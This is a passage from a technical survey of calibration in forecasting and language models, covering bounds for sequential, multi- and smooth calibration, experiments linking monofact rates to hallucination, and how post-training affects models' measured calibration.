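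A logarithmic factor reduces this bound slightly, and Qiao and Valiant state the result as $T^{0.528}$. Even if a constant fraction of signs survived $k$ rounds on $k$ cells, so that $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this formula would give only $T^{0.6}$.

### Moving both bounds

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed the game so that A may reuse a cell once its sign is gone. They also converted signs into calibration error more efficiently, with an exponent of $(\beta+1)/(\alpha+2)$. Qiao and Valiant's values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ already give an exponent of about 0.535, though neither paper includes this calculation.

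The rest of the improvement comes from a better strategy for A, which does not depend on what F writes. The smallest case has four cells and two rounds. A picks one of the two middle cells at random, and then one of the two end cells at random. The sign F writes in the first round, + or −, has a 50% chance of surviving the second. In general, for whole numbers $d \ge j$, the strategy uses $\binom{d}{j}$ rounds and $\binom{d}{j}2^{d-j}$ cells, and every sign survives with probability at least $2^{-j}$. Making $j$ about 15% of a large $d$ gives a lower bound of order $T^{0.54389}$.

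Because A ignores F, the adversary can choose the entire sequence of rainy and dry days before the first forecast, and every forecaster will still have an expected error of this order. Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to react to the forecasts, which real weather doesn't do.

Dagan and colleagues also lowered the upper bound by turning a good strategy for F into a forecasting method. The forecaster states a probability slightly above or below the true chance of rain, which corresponds to F choosing a sign. This adds a little error, but she then knows in which direction the error will build up. When the true chance of rain later falls on the side of an old forecast that would offset its error, she repeats that forecast.

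F's strategy divides the row of cells into halves, those halves into quarters, and so on. If A plays mostly in one half, the game is effectively smaller. If A keeps switching between halves, the switches erase many signs. The harder case is when A plays for a long time in the left half and then moves to the right for good. That move erases every minus sign on the left, so F can safely write more minus signs on the right, which leaves fewer plus signs overall. In every case F gains a constant factor at each level of division, and these gains multiply. So at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs survive $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, for some positive constant $\varepsilon$, and the forecaster's error is at most of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

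The improvement matters mainly because it shows that $T^{2/3}$ is not the true rate. Dagan and colleagues do not specify $\varepsilon$, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) addresses that gap. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would lower the bound for a million rounds by only about 7%.

Their proof also first assumes that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain, then removes that assumption with the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide a usable algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) supplied one. The algorithm makes up a chance of rain each day and feeds it to the method of Dagan and colleagues. For every probability the forecaster has stated, it records how far the made-up chances have drifted from the outcomes. It then chooses the next made-up chance at random so that these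 discrepancies stay small on average whether or not it rains. This is similar to forecast hedging.

"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in $T$, specifically $T^{7/2}\log T$. For a million rounds that is about $10^{22}$ steps, ignoring constants. The error bound is also multiplied by $\log_2 T$, which is about 20 for a million rounds. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, Zhang's bound would fall below $T^{2/3}$ only when $T$ had almost 600 digits.

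### Cumulative error and error per round

All of these bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so dividing them by $T$ gives an average error that shrinks as $T$ grows. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Bound on cumulative error | Total, $T = 10^6$ | Per round, $T = 10^6$ | Per round, $T = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, coin flips: $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00003 |
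| Lower, Qiao and Valiant: $T^{0.528}$ | 1,470 | 0.0015 | 0.00006 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues: $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,830 | 0.0018 | 0.00008 |
| Upper, classic: $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00100 |

After a million rounds, the unavoidable calibration error is about 0.002 per forecast, and a known method achieves about 0.01. By contrast, if the monofact rate is 0.4 and the model makes no errors, the monofact bound is still 0.4 with a billion examples.

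Qiao and Valiant's theorem shows that the total error must eventually grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$, but the constants in the proof make the bound weak for games of realistic length. For a million rounds, the proof guarantees a lower bound of less than 0.01 on the total error, while coin flips force an error of 400.

The adversarial setting is also pessimistic about ordinary weather. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, show that if the chance of rain never changes, a very simple method has an error of about $\sqrt{T}$. The forecaster works in periods of doubling length, and throughout each one she states the frequency of rain in all earlier periods. They also describe methods that adapt to how much the weather changes. Let $C$ be the sum, over all days, of the distance between that day's chance of rain and the median chance. Up to logarithmic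 factors, the error is then at most

$$\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3}.$$

If the chance of rain differs from its median by an average of 0.001 over a million days, $C$ and both terms are 1,000. The error reaches order $T^{2/3}$ only if $C$ is of order $T$. The forecaster doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. If the weather instead consists of $W$ stretches, each with a constant chance of rain, the error is at most about $\sqrt{WT}$.

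### Multicalibration

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups of days. For example, the days on which she forecasts a 50% chance of rain may include weekdays on which it always rains and weekends on which it never does. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a given list, and its error is the calibration error of the worst group. A group may depend on circumstances known in advance, such as the day of the week, and in the general version also on the forecast itself.

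*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the general version of online multicalibration, any forecaster has a multicalibration error of order at least $T^{2/3}$ against some adversary. Known methods achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. Since ordinary calibration allows a slightly smaller exponent, multicalibration is strictly harder.

In the proof, the forecaster knows the true chance of rain each day, which cycles through about $T^{1/3}$ values between 1/4 and 3/4. The days fall into three groups, depending on whether her forecast is too high by at least a small margin, too low by at least that margin, or within the margin. If her forecasts are often off by at least the margin, errors accumulate in one of the first two groups, where they can't cancel because they all have the same sign. If her forecasts are mostly within the margin, random variation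 in the weather still causes error. For example, over a million days with 100 different chances of rain, each chance occurs 10,000 times and its count of rainy days differs from the expected count by about 100, for a total error of about 10,000. The strategies that reduce ordinary calibration error all require forecasts that differ from the true chance, so the groups remove their advantage.

If the groups depend only on circumstances and their number is fixed, they add no extra difficulty, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of an ordinary method for each combination of groups. For weekdays and weekends, that means two copies. But the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors, for a suitable list of groups whose number grows as $(\log T)^3$.

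### Smooth calibration

Smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, has a lower rate, now known to be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that every forecaster has an expected cumulative error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$ against some adversary. Forecasters that achieve this rate were already known, but the best earlier lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$.

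Coin flips aren't enough to prove this result, because the forecaster can keep her smooth calibration error against them below a power of $\log T$ by adjusting her forecasts slightly. If it has rained more often than she forecast, she can say 51% instead of 50% for a while. Smooth calibration error lets the excess of rain at 50% cancel against a shortage at 51%. Ordinary calibration error counts the two probabilities separately, so the adjustment doesn't reduce it.

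The adversary that Ji and Gu construct makes these adjustments expensive. It tracks $S$, the number of rainy days so far minus the number her forecasts called for, and sets the next chance of rain to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3S}{4\sqrt{T}}.$$

If it has rained too often, rain becomes more likely. To bring $S$ down she must state a probability higher still, which moves her forecasts far enough from 50% for the smooth measure to detect the mismatch. If she doesn't adjust, $S$ wanders until it reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$ in one direction or the other. The adversary then repeats the same outcome for the rest of the game, as in early stopping. Ji and Gu extend the result to an adversary that fixes all the outcomes in advance. (They report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, partly developed the ideas for the proof under their guidance.)

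The theorem implies that some adversary can force the expected total distance from calibration over a million rounds to be at least 29. Ji and Gu cite a method that keeps this total at or below $2\sqrt{T}+1$ over $T$ rounds for every sequence of outcomes, which is 2,001 for a million rounds. The best guarantee per round therefore lies between about 0.00003 and 0.002.

### Outcomes, birthdays and clarifying questions

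These theorems concern forecasts of yes-or-no events, not text generation. They could apply to a language model that states a probability that each of its answers is correct, receives feedback on whether it was, and adjusts the next probability. If the questions were about the birthdays of people it has no information about, feedback could bring its stated confidence to about 1/365. But its average total variation distance from the target would stay close to 1, because one person's birthday gives no information about the next person's.

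The reply to a clarifying question doesn't show whether an earlier answer was correct, so the model can't use it to offset an excess of wrong answers at some stated probability. The rates above therefore don't predict whether or how quickly calibration error falls over a conversation.

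## Experiments with bigram models and multi-turn dialogue

Checking the monofact bound directly requires knowing the target distribution, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Two groups of researchers therefore built small corpora in which they set the frequency of every fact. One group, Li and colleagues, also ran dialogues in which a model generates questions, and measured how the model's calibration error changed from turn to turn.

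### Film facts and a model with a short memory

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) started with 20,000 facts about films from IMDb. Each fact lists an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, such as "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". They gave each fact a random number of copies, which set its probability under the target distribution, and drew 5,000 training examples at random from all the copies. They trained a bigram model, in which each generated item depends only on the one before it. The model generated 5,000 statements, and any that were not among the 20,000 facts counted as errors.

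The numbers of copies control the monofact rate. Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues gives its average as approximately $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is again the average number of times prompt $i$ appears in the sample. With 100 equally likely prompts, this is $e^{-N/100}$, or about 0.37 for 100 examples and 0.00005 for 1,000. The rate is so low for 1,000 examples because each prompt then appears ten times on average and hardly any appears just once.

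If all 20,000 film facts were equally common, each would appear 0.25 times on average in a sample of 5,000, and the expected monofact rate would be $e^{-0.25}$, or about 78%. When the averages are this low, making the frequencies less equal lowers the rate. Miao and Kearns did this with a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies, and produced monofact rates from about 80% down to 0. Gaussian and Poisson distributions gave most facts similar numbers of copies, so the rate stayed high whatever the settings.

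With Pareto counts, the error rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45% as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 80%. The Gaussian counts allowed only a narrow range of monofact rates, and the correlation over that range was much weaker.

### Errors without any missing facts

A bigram model can make errors even if every fact appears many times in its training data. Suppose the only two facts in the world are the one about *Dune: Part Two* and "Amy Adams, Jeremy Renner, Arrival, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2016", and each makes up half of the training data. The model predicts the year only from "Science Fiction", so it generates 2016 or 2024 with equal probability. Half of its statements therefore give a film the wrong year, even though the monofact rate is 0.

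Now suppose *Dune: Part Two* makes up 99% of a large sample and *Arrival* 1%. The model gives the wrong year in 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, of its statements. The monofact rate is still 0, so uneven frequencies alone can reduce this kind of error.

The Pareto setting in the film experiments changes the unevenness and the monofact rate together, so some of the fall in errors that accompanies a lower monofact rate probably comes from the unevenness. Miao and Kearns suggest much the same mechanism, in which common facts dominate the model's choice of the next item. They also report that models with a longer memory made fewer errors, other factors being equal. A model whose memory covered all the earlier items in a statement would only repeat its training examples, and would make no errors at any monofact rate.

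A cleaner experiment would keep the target distribution fixed and vary the sample size. That would change the monofact rate without changing how unevenly the facts are distributed.

### Miscalibration introduced on purpose

Under Kalai and Vempala's bound, a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors. To test this, Miao and Kearns took a trained bigram model and counted some of its training examples one extra time. This shifted the model's probabilities toward those examples without changing the training sample, so the monofact rate stayed the same.

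The researchers increased the number of double-counted examples in steps of 312, about 6% of the sample. Miscalibration rose sharply at the first step and stayed high, then fell back to its original level as the number approached 5,000, because counting every example twice leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The error rate was lower while miscalibration was high, and it fell the most, by up to 50%, for samples with high monofact rates.

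In the two-film world with equal frequencies, the model gives probability 1/4 to each of four statements, two true and two false, and its $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ is 0 because these probabilities are all equal. If we count every *Dune: Part Two* example twice, that film's share of the examples rises to 2/3. The error rate then falls from 0.50 to 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.44, but $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ rises from 0 to 0.44.

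Miao and Kearns conclude that some miscalibration appears necessary to reduce errors, and that developers should reconsider how aggressively they remove duplicates from training data. The first conclusion follows from the theorem when the monofact rate is high and the model is already near the bound. But errors fell here because the extra examples were true. Counting some of the model's own false statements as extra training examples would also have miscalibrated it, but would have made its errors more frequent.

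Results from a bigram model don't fully support the advice about duplicates. Repeating favoured documents more often in training may make a language model less useful in other ways, which a bigram model of film facts can't show because it has no other tasks.

### Random statements in a long prompt

Miao and Kearns also tested Gemini, a Google language model. They generated a million statements from a template about two people who meet to discuss a secret message, with random names, places and numbers, and a random string of characters as the message. They gave Gemini more than 1,000 of these statements in a prompt, some repeated, and asked it to produce more. Over 100 rounds, Gemini's error rate rose as the monofact rate of the statements in the prompt increased from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian counts, which gave monofact rates only between 70% and 90%, they found no relationship between the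 two rates.

The random message makes these facts arbitrary, unlike the film facts, where a film's director, for example, is a clue to its genre. The message has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so Gemini could practically never produce a true statement that was not in the prompt. Its error rate was therefore the share of its statements that were not exact copies. Gemini copied less when the statements in its prompt were less repetitive. This fits the theory, but a model that followed an instruction to copy would make no errors, whatever the monofact rate.

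### A trend or a test of the inequality

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* cites these simulations as evidence that more novelty in the training data leads to more errors, as Kalai and Vempala predicted. However, their theorem sets a lower bound only on the sum of the error rate and the miscalibration, so a model could meet a higher bound by becoming more miscalibrated without making more errors.

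In the bigram experiment, the model's error rate was only 45% at a monofact rate of 80%. If the theorem's conditions hold, its miscalibration must be at least 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.09, or 0.26. The 0.09 is the sampling term for 5,000 examples and 99% confidence, and the sparsity term is negligible because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. The model would be miscalibrated because it can't generate a film title that is absent from its sample, so it gives far too little probability to the unseen part of the target.

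Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration was higher at higher monofact rates before they intervened. To test the inequality, one would add the error rate and the miscalibration for each run and compare the sum with the monofact rate. They say they instead treat the inequality as an approximation and study how its terms vary together.

The bigram study by Li and colleagues has almost the same design as Miao and Kearns's, which they don't cite. They also used six-part film facts from IMDb, samples of 5,000 and numbers of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution. As the monofact rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, calibration error, error rate and entropy all rose. They say the result validates the relationship in Theorem 1, their lower bound on calibration error.

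The experiment is weak evidence for the inequality. The plotted calibration errors run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the error rates from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. After subtracting the sampling term, the theorem requires a calibration error of only about 0.01 at the lowest error rate and 0.31 at the highest. The measured values are so far above these minimums that they would also satisfy a much stronger inequality and many false ones.

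Part of the reason is that Li and colleagues measured total variation distance in this study. As shown earlier, this distance can't be much below the missing mass, whatever the error rate. At a monofact rate of 0.8, it should therefore be at least about 0.8, which is close to what they found. Their results do not include the threshold calibration error δ, which their proof concerns.

Entropy rises with the monofact rate because high monofact rates in this design come from target distributions that are close to uniform. Such targets have high entropy, so a model trained on them will too.

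The study also doesn't establish what Li and colleagues call their first insight, that reducing the monofact rate is an effective way to reduce calibration error. They reduced the rate by making the world more repetitive. A developer who wants a better model of a given world can't do that, and can only collect more or different data.

### Detective cases and situation puzzles

For the dialogue study, Li and colleagues used AR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to ask for the information it needs. In a detective case, the model reads a short description of a murder with five suspects and must name the murderer. One case concerns a historian killed with a marble bust in a mansion library. In a situation puzzle, the model must explain something strange, such as how a man who never left his hometown was seen in two countries at once. (He has an identical twin abroad.)

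On each turn the model asks one question of at most 20 words. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, stands in for a person and has the full case file. It answers with "yes", "no", a short fact, or "It doesn't matter" if the question is irrelevant. Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: three sizes of Qwen2.5, LLaMA3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They used 100 queries with up to 20 turns each, and sampled eight answers per query at each turn to estimate the model's distribution. Calibration error here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the target.

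They report that calibration error started above 0.5, fell steadily, and settled at around 0.2 within roughly 10 turns. The starting value can only describe the detective cases, since the plot for the puzzles stops at 0.4. The pace varied by model, with Qwen2.5-7B coming close to zero by turn 15 and another Qwen2.5 model beginning to level off only around turn 18, at about 0.23. Qwen2.5-7B also answered the questions, which may have helped it phrase questions that the answerer would handle well.

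In a detective case only one suspect is guilty, so the target gives that suspect probability 1. If a share $a$ of the model's answers name the murderer, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a\log_2 a - (1+a)\log_2(1+a)\big].$$

It depends only on how often the model is right. The table shows some values calculated from the formula, which are not results from the paper.

| Share of answers naming the murderer | Error rate | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
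|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (an even guess among five suspects) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

If all the cases were alike, a fall in average divergence from 0.5 to 0.2 would mean that the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 65%. That is a real improvement in accuracy, but calibration in the ordinary sense could get worse at the same time. Suppose a model starts by spreading its answers evenly over the five suspects and ends by naming one suspect with certainty, correctly in 80% of cases. Its average divergence falls from 0.61 to 0.20, but its expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20.

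The reported error rates don't fit these definitions. The plot of error rates for the detective cases has an axis that ends at 0.15. With a single correct answer, the total variation distance equals the error rate, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance. An average error rate of 0.15 would therefore limit the average calibration error to 0.15, well below the reported starting value of more than 0.5. Li and colleagues must have computed at least one of the two quantities differently. The starting calibration error is plausible for a model that is mostly guessing, so the error rate is more likely to be wrong.

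### Choosing which question to ask

Li and colleagues then propose the Interactive Learning Strategy, a method for choosing questions. The model writes several candidate questions and predicts how the user would answer each one. The method selects the question with the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted answers and simulated answers from the user. The idea is that the model has most to learn from a reply it can't predict.

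They compared the new method with two baselines. Random picks a candidate question at random, and SelfSelect has the model pick the one it rates most informative. On two sets of ambiguous questions, with Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B, calibration error fell faster with the new method. SelfSelect was sometimes worse than Random. On TruthfulQA, calibration error after five turns was 0.373 with the new method, 0.424 with Random and 0.420 with SelfSelect. On ToolBench, a set of software-tool tasks, the figures were 0.600, 0.665 and 0.622 in the same order, although SelfSelect had lower error than the new method on the second turn.

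The comparison isn't fair to the baselines. The simulated user knows the intended meaning of the original question and the correct answer, and the new method consults it about every candidate question before choosing one. With a real person, the method would have to ask all of the candidates, about 10 to 15 per turn in the settings that worked best, to decide which one to ask.

The way Li and colleagues score free-form answers is also a problem. A model grades each answer from 0 to 4, and calibration error is the divergence between the distribution of grades and a fixed reference, which gives the five grades probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. A model whose answers all received the top grade would have a calibration error of about 0.40, which is higher than the score of 0.373 on TruthfulQA. To reach zero, it would have to give some mediocre answers, in the proportions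 set by the reference.

Li and colleagues can't have used the error rate formula they published. It divides each grade by 10, so even a perfect answer would have an error rate of 0.6, but the rates they report for TruthfulQA are all below 0.42. Dividing by 4 would make more sense. Their method may well choose good questions, and they also report that it produced the highest share of valid answers. But small differences in calibration error between the methods are hard to interpret.

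They also use Theorem 2 to decide how to sample candidate questions. Uneven frequencies minimise the monofact rate for small samples and equal frequencies minimise it for large ones, so they want the sampling to start with common questions and become more even over time. They raise the natural probabilities to a power that increases from 1 to between 2 and 5, then rescale, but this makes the sampling less even. For example, squaring and rescaling changes the probabilities of two questions from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.94 and 0.06. A power that decreased from 1 toward 0 would make the probabilities more even.

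### A new prompt and the same training sample

Li and colleagues present the dialogue study as a test of whether interaction can close the gap left by their lower bound. But a reply changes the prompt, not the training sample, so the monofact rate stays the same across turns.

In a detective case, the longer prompt contains facts from the case file that the model could not otherwise know, so the replies serve the same role as documents found by a search. With five equally likely suspects and no evidence, the average total variation distance is at least 0.8. Once the replies identify the murderer, the minimum is 0. The theorem for fixed samples would still hold if calibration error had stayed level or risen over the 20 turns.

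The study doesn't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the information gained. Putting the same facts into the prompt at the start, with no dialogue, would test this. If calibration error is equally low, the information matters and the dialogue is only one way to supply it.

Interaction during training would be closer to the subject of the theorem, but it wouldn't reduce errors by lowering the monofact rate. If each of the 100 equally likely prompts above has an arbitrary answer, a learner that receives 100 random examples will miss about 37% of the prompts and have a monofact rate of about 0.37. A learner that can choose its questions will ask about each prompt once and miss none, but its monofact rate will be 1 because every fact occurs exactly once in its training data.

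## Calibration measured in trained language models

Nobody knows the target distribution of a model trained on ordinary text, so most researchers instead measure expected calibration error, which requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was correct. The measured error depends on the size of the test as well as on the model, so some reported errors are too small to distinguish from zero.

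### Binning bias

The perfectly calibrated forecaster from earlier, whose forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a true calibration error of 0. But if we sort $n$ of her forecasts into $B$ bins, her binned calibration error will be about $0.31\sqrt{B/n}$ on average. This is because the number of positive outcomes in each bin differs slightly from the expected number by chance, and binned calibration error takes the absolute value of each difference, so the differences add up across bins instead of cancelling.

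| Forecasts | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

The bias is smaller for a model whose confidences are mostly close to 1, because its outcomes vary less. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias, but then more of the real errors cancel within each bin. A binned estimate of calibration error can therefore be too high or too low.

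Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, remove the upward bias for a version of the measure that squares the gaps. Let $r_i$ be the outcome minus the forecast for the $i$-th of the $n_b$ forecasts in a bin. The usual estimate squares the average of the $r_i$, which includes the product of each $r_i$ with itself. Those products are never negative, so they push the estimate up even when the forecasts are calibrated. The corrected estimate leaves them out:

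$$\frac{1}{n_b(n_b-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} r_i r_j.$$

For a calibrated model, the estimate averages 0, though a single estimate can be negative. Sun and colleagues also derive a confidence interval. If the interval includes 0, the test gives no evidence that the model is miscalibrated. They found that intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the test data, miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small.

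### How precisely a test can measure the error

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how precise any estimate of expected calibration error can be. The answer depends on three quantities:

- $m$ is the number of test answers with a grade of right or wrong.
- $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on the test.
- $L$ describes how smoothly the calibration gap varies. The gap at confidence $v$ is $\Delta(v) = \Pr(o = 1 \mid v) - v$, and it changes by at most $L$ times the change in $v$.

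Wang's main claim is that no method can guarantee an average estimation error below order

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

and that binning achieves this. With $B$ bins, the gap varies by at most $L/B$ within a bin, so cancellation can hide at most that much error. Chance contributes at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. More bins reduce the first and increase the second, and the two are equal when $B = (L^2m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$. Both are then $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$.

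The MMLU test has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Wang reports an error rate of 0.16 for Llama 3.1 405B and estimates $L$ at about 1.4. The best number of bins is then about 56, and the formula gives a precision of 0.025, though Wang's text gives 0.028. The measured calibration error is 0.118, so this model is clearly miscalibrated. But the test can't reliably distinguish a model with an error of 0.03 from one with 0.04. For a single subject with 250 questions, an error rate of 0.15 and an $L$ of 1, the precision worsens to 0.084. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors.

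If the model's error rate $\varepsilon$ falls to a tenth of its value, the estimation error falls by only a little more than half, while the miscalibration we would want to detect may fall to a tenth. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error of exactly $\varepsilon$, so an estimate has to be at least that precise to be useful. Setting the precision equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $m = L/\varepsilon^2$. With $L = 1$, that is 100 graded answers at an error rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1%, and a million at 0.1%.

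Miscalibration is easier to find when a model always states the same confidence. One bin is then enough, and we need only a few times $1/\varepsilon$ answers to compare that confidence with the model's accuracy. With fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ answers, even this comparison fails. A model that errs once in a thousand answers has a 61% chance of making no errors on a test of 500 questions, and its results would then look the same as those of a model that never errs.

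The calculation for binning is sound, but the proof that no method can do better is less secure. It assumes that the model's confidences cluster near $1-\varepsilon$, and it loses a logarithmic factor. Its intermediate steps also seem to give only $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ when converted back into calibration error, which is the rate in a simpler theorem of Wang's and is about 0.003 for MMLU instead of 0.025. An alternative proof in the appendix fails because all the cases it compares have the same calibration error. The cube-root rate may still be right, since Wang adapts a method statisticians developed in 1999 for a similar problem.

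Wang also claims that an auditor can reach $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ by choosing which confidence levels to test. The proof assumes that a smooth gap can't stay close to zero over a wide range of confidences, but a perfectly calibrated model has a gap of zero everywhere.

Wang also shows that measuring calibration requires graded answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if 90% of the answers are correct, and 0.9 if none are. Without an answer key the two cases look identical, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them. Using the model or another model to check the answers gives no guarantee either, unless we already know something about how reliable the checker is.

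Sampling error in a calibration measurement does not limit how well calibrated a model can be. A forecaster who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin has a true calibration error of 0, and the small errors in her record are due to chance. A larger test makes the measurement more accurate but does not change the forecaster. The monofact bound applies to the model itself, so more test data cannot lower it.

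### Distance from the true probabilities

The distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones can be impossible to measure, even with a large test. Suppose a model gives each of a huge number of numbered coins a 0.3 probability of heads. In one world, every coin lands heads 30% of the time. In another, 30% of the coins always land heads and the rest always land tails. If we flip each coin at most once, we see about 30% heads either way and can't tell which world we are in. The model is calibrated in both, but its average distance from the true probabilities is 0 in the first world and 0.42 in the second.

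Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove a general version for yes-or-no predictions. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability for input $x$, and let $B_f$ be the average of the smaller of $f(x)$ and $1 - f(x)$. Suppose that a test has $n$ examples and that no input has a probability above $1/(10n^2)$. Then no procedure can meet both of these requirements:

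- If the predictions equal the true probabilities, accept them more than two-thirds of the time.
- If their average distance from the true probabilities is above $B_f/2$, accept them less than one-third of the time.

In the coin example $B_f$ is 0.3, so we couldn't distinguish a distance of 0 from a distance of 0.42. The condition on the inputs keeps the chance of a repeated input below 5%. Without repeats, random outcomes and fixed but unknown outcomes produce the same data. A larger test helps only if some inputs repeat.

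Li and colleagues define calibration error as the average distance from the target. Long prompts rarely repeat, so a test set with one response per prompt can't show that this distance is small without further assumptions. If we assume, for example, that each question has a single correct answer and the target always gives it, the distance is the error rate, which is easy to measure.

Calibration is different because it concerns groups of predictions. Gao and colleagues measure it by the largest mismatch between predicted and actual positives over any range of predictions. For a fixed model, the value measured on $n$ test examples approaches the true value at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, with no assumption about smoothness or repeats. They also show that calibrated predictions are a sound basis for decisions when no other information is available. If a missed case is four times as bad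 as a false alarm, the best rule is to act whenever the prediction is at least 0.2, whether or not it is the true probability for that case.

### Base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over meanings in more than 650 evaluations, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used maths problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The model's confidence was the share of its 50 sampled responses that gave the most common answer. This is an estimate, and with 50 samples a true share of 0.6 will typically come out about 0.07 too high or too low. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a form of expected calibration error that smooths over nearby confidences instead of using bins.

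Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration was about as good in models below a billion parameters as in much larger ones, and it was no better in more accurate models. These results are what one would expect from the theory of next-token prediction.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which kind of tuning was responsible. The base model and a version tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version tuned further by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, was much less well calibrated. The comparison covers only one model family, but it fits the theory, because tuning on examples uses the cross-entropy loss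 and preference tuning doesn't.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning on maths problems were underconfident when confidence was measured as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. That answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.6, and if such answers are nearly always correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.4. The underconfidence depends partly on which answer we grade, because a single sampled answer is wrong much more often than the most common one.

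Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU in six models. The post-trained versions here use their normal chat format.

| Model | Base accuracy | Base calibration error | Post-trained accuracy | Post-trained calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
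| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without the chat format, which let them attribute 0.131 of the increase to the tuning and 0.027 to the format.

The post-trained Gemma models have calibration errors almost equal to their error rates, as would a model that is certain of every answer. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they score all four options of each question, but these values fit a calculation on the top answer only. A model that is certain of every answer and right on 58% of them would have an error of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 on the top answer.)

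The test seems to have had only about five questions per subject, since 15 of the 18 accuracies in the paper's comparison correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 285. With so few questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have a binned error of 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests, and the differences between them are weak evidence about which is better calibrated. The increase after tuning is mostly too large to be explained by the small sample.

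### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether post-trained models give higher confidence to answers that appear to be their own. They presented each answer option either as something the model had already said or as something the user had proposed, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was attributed to the model, by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases such as "very high". Attributing the answer to the user instead of the model reduced calibration error by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The effect varied widely. With phrases, the reduction was 0.436 for Qwen3 30B and only 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B.

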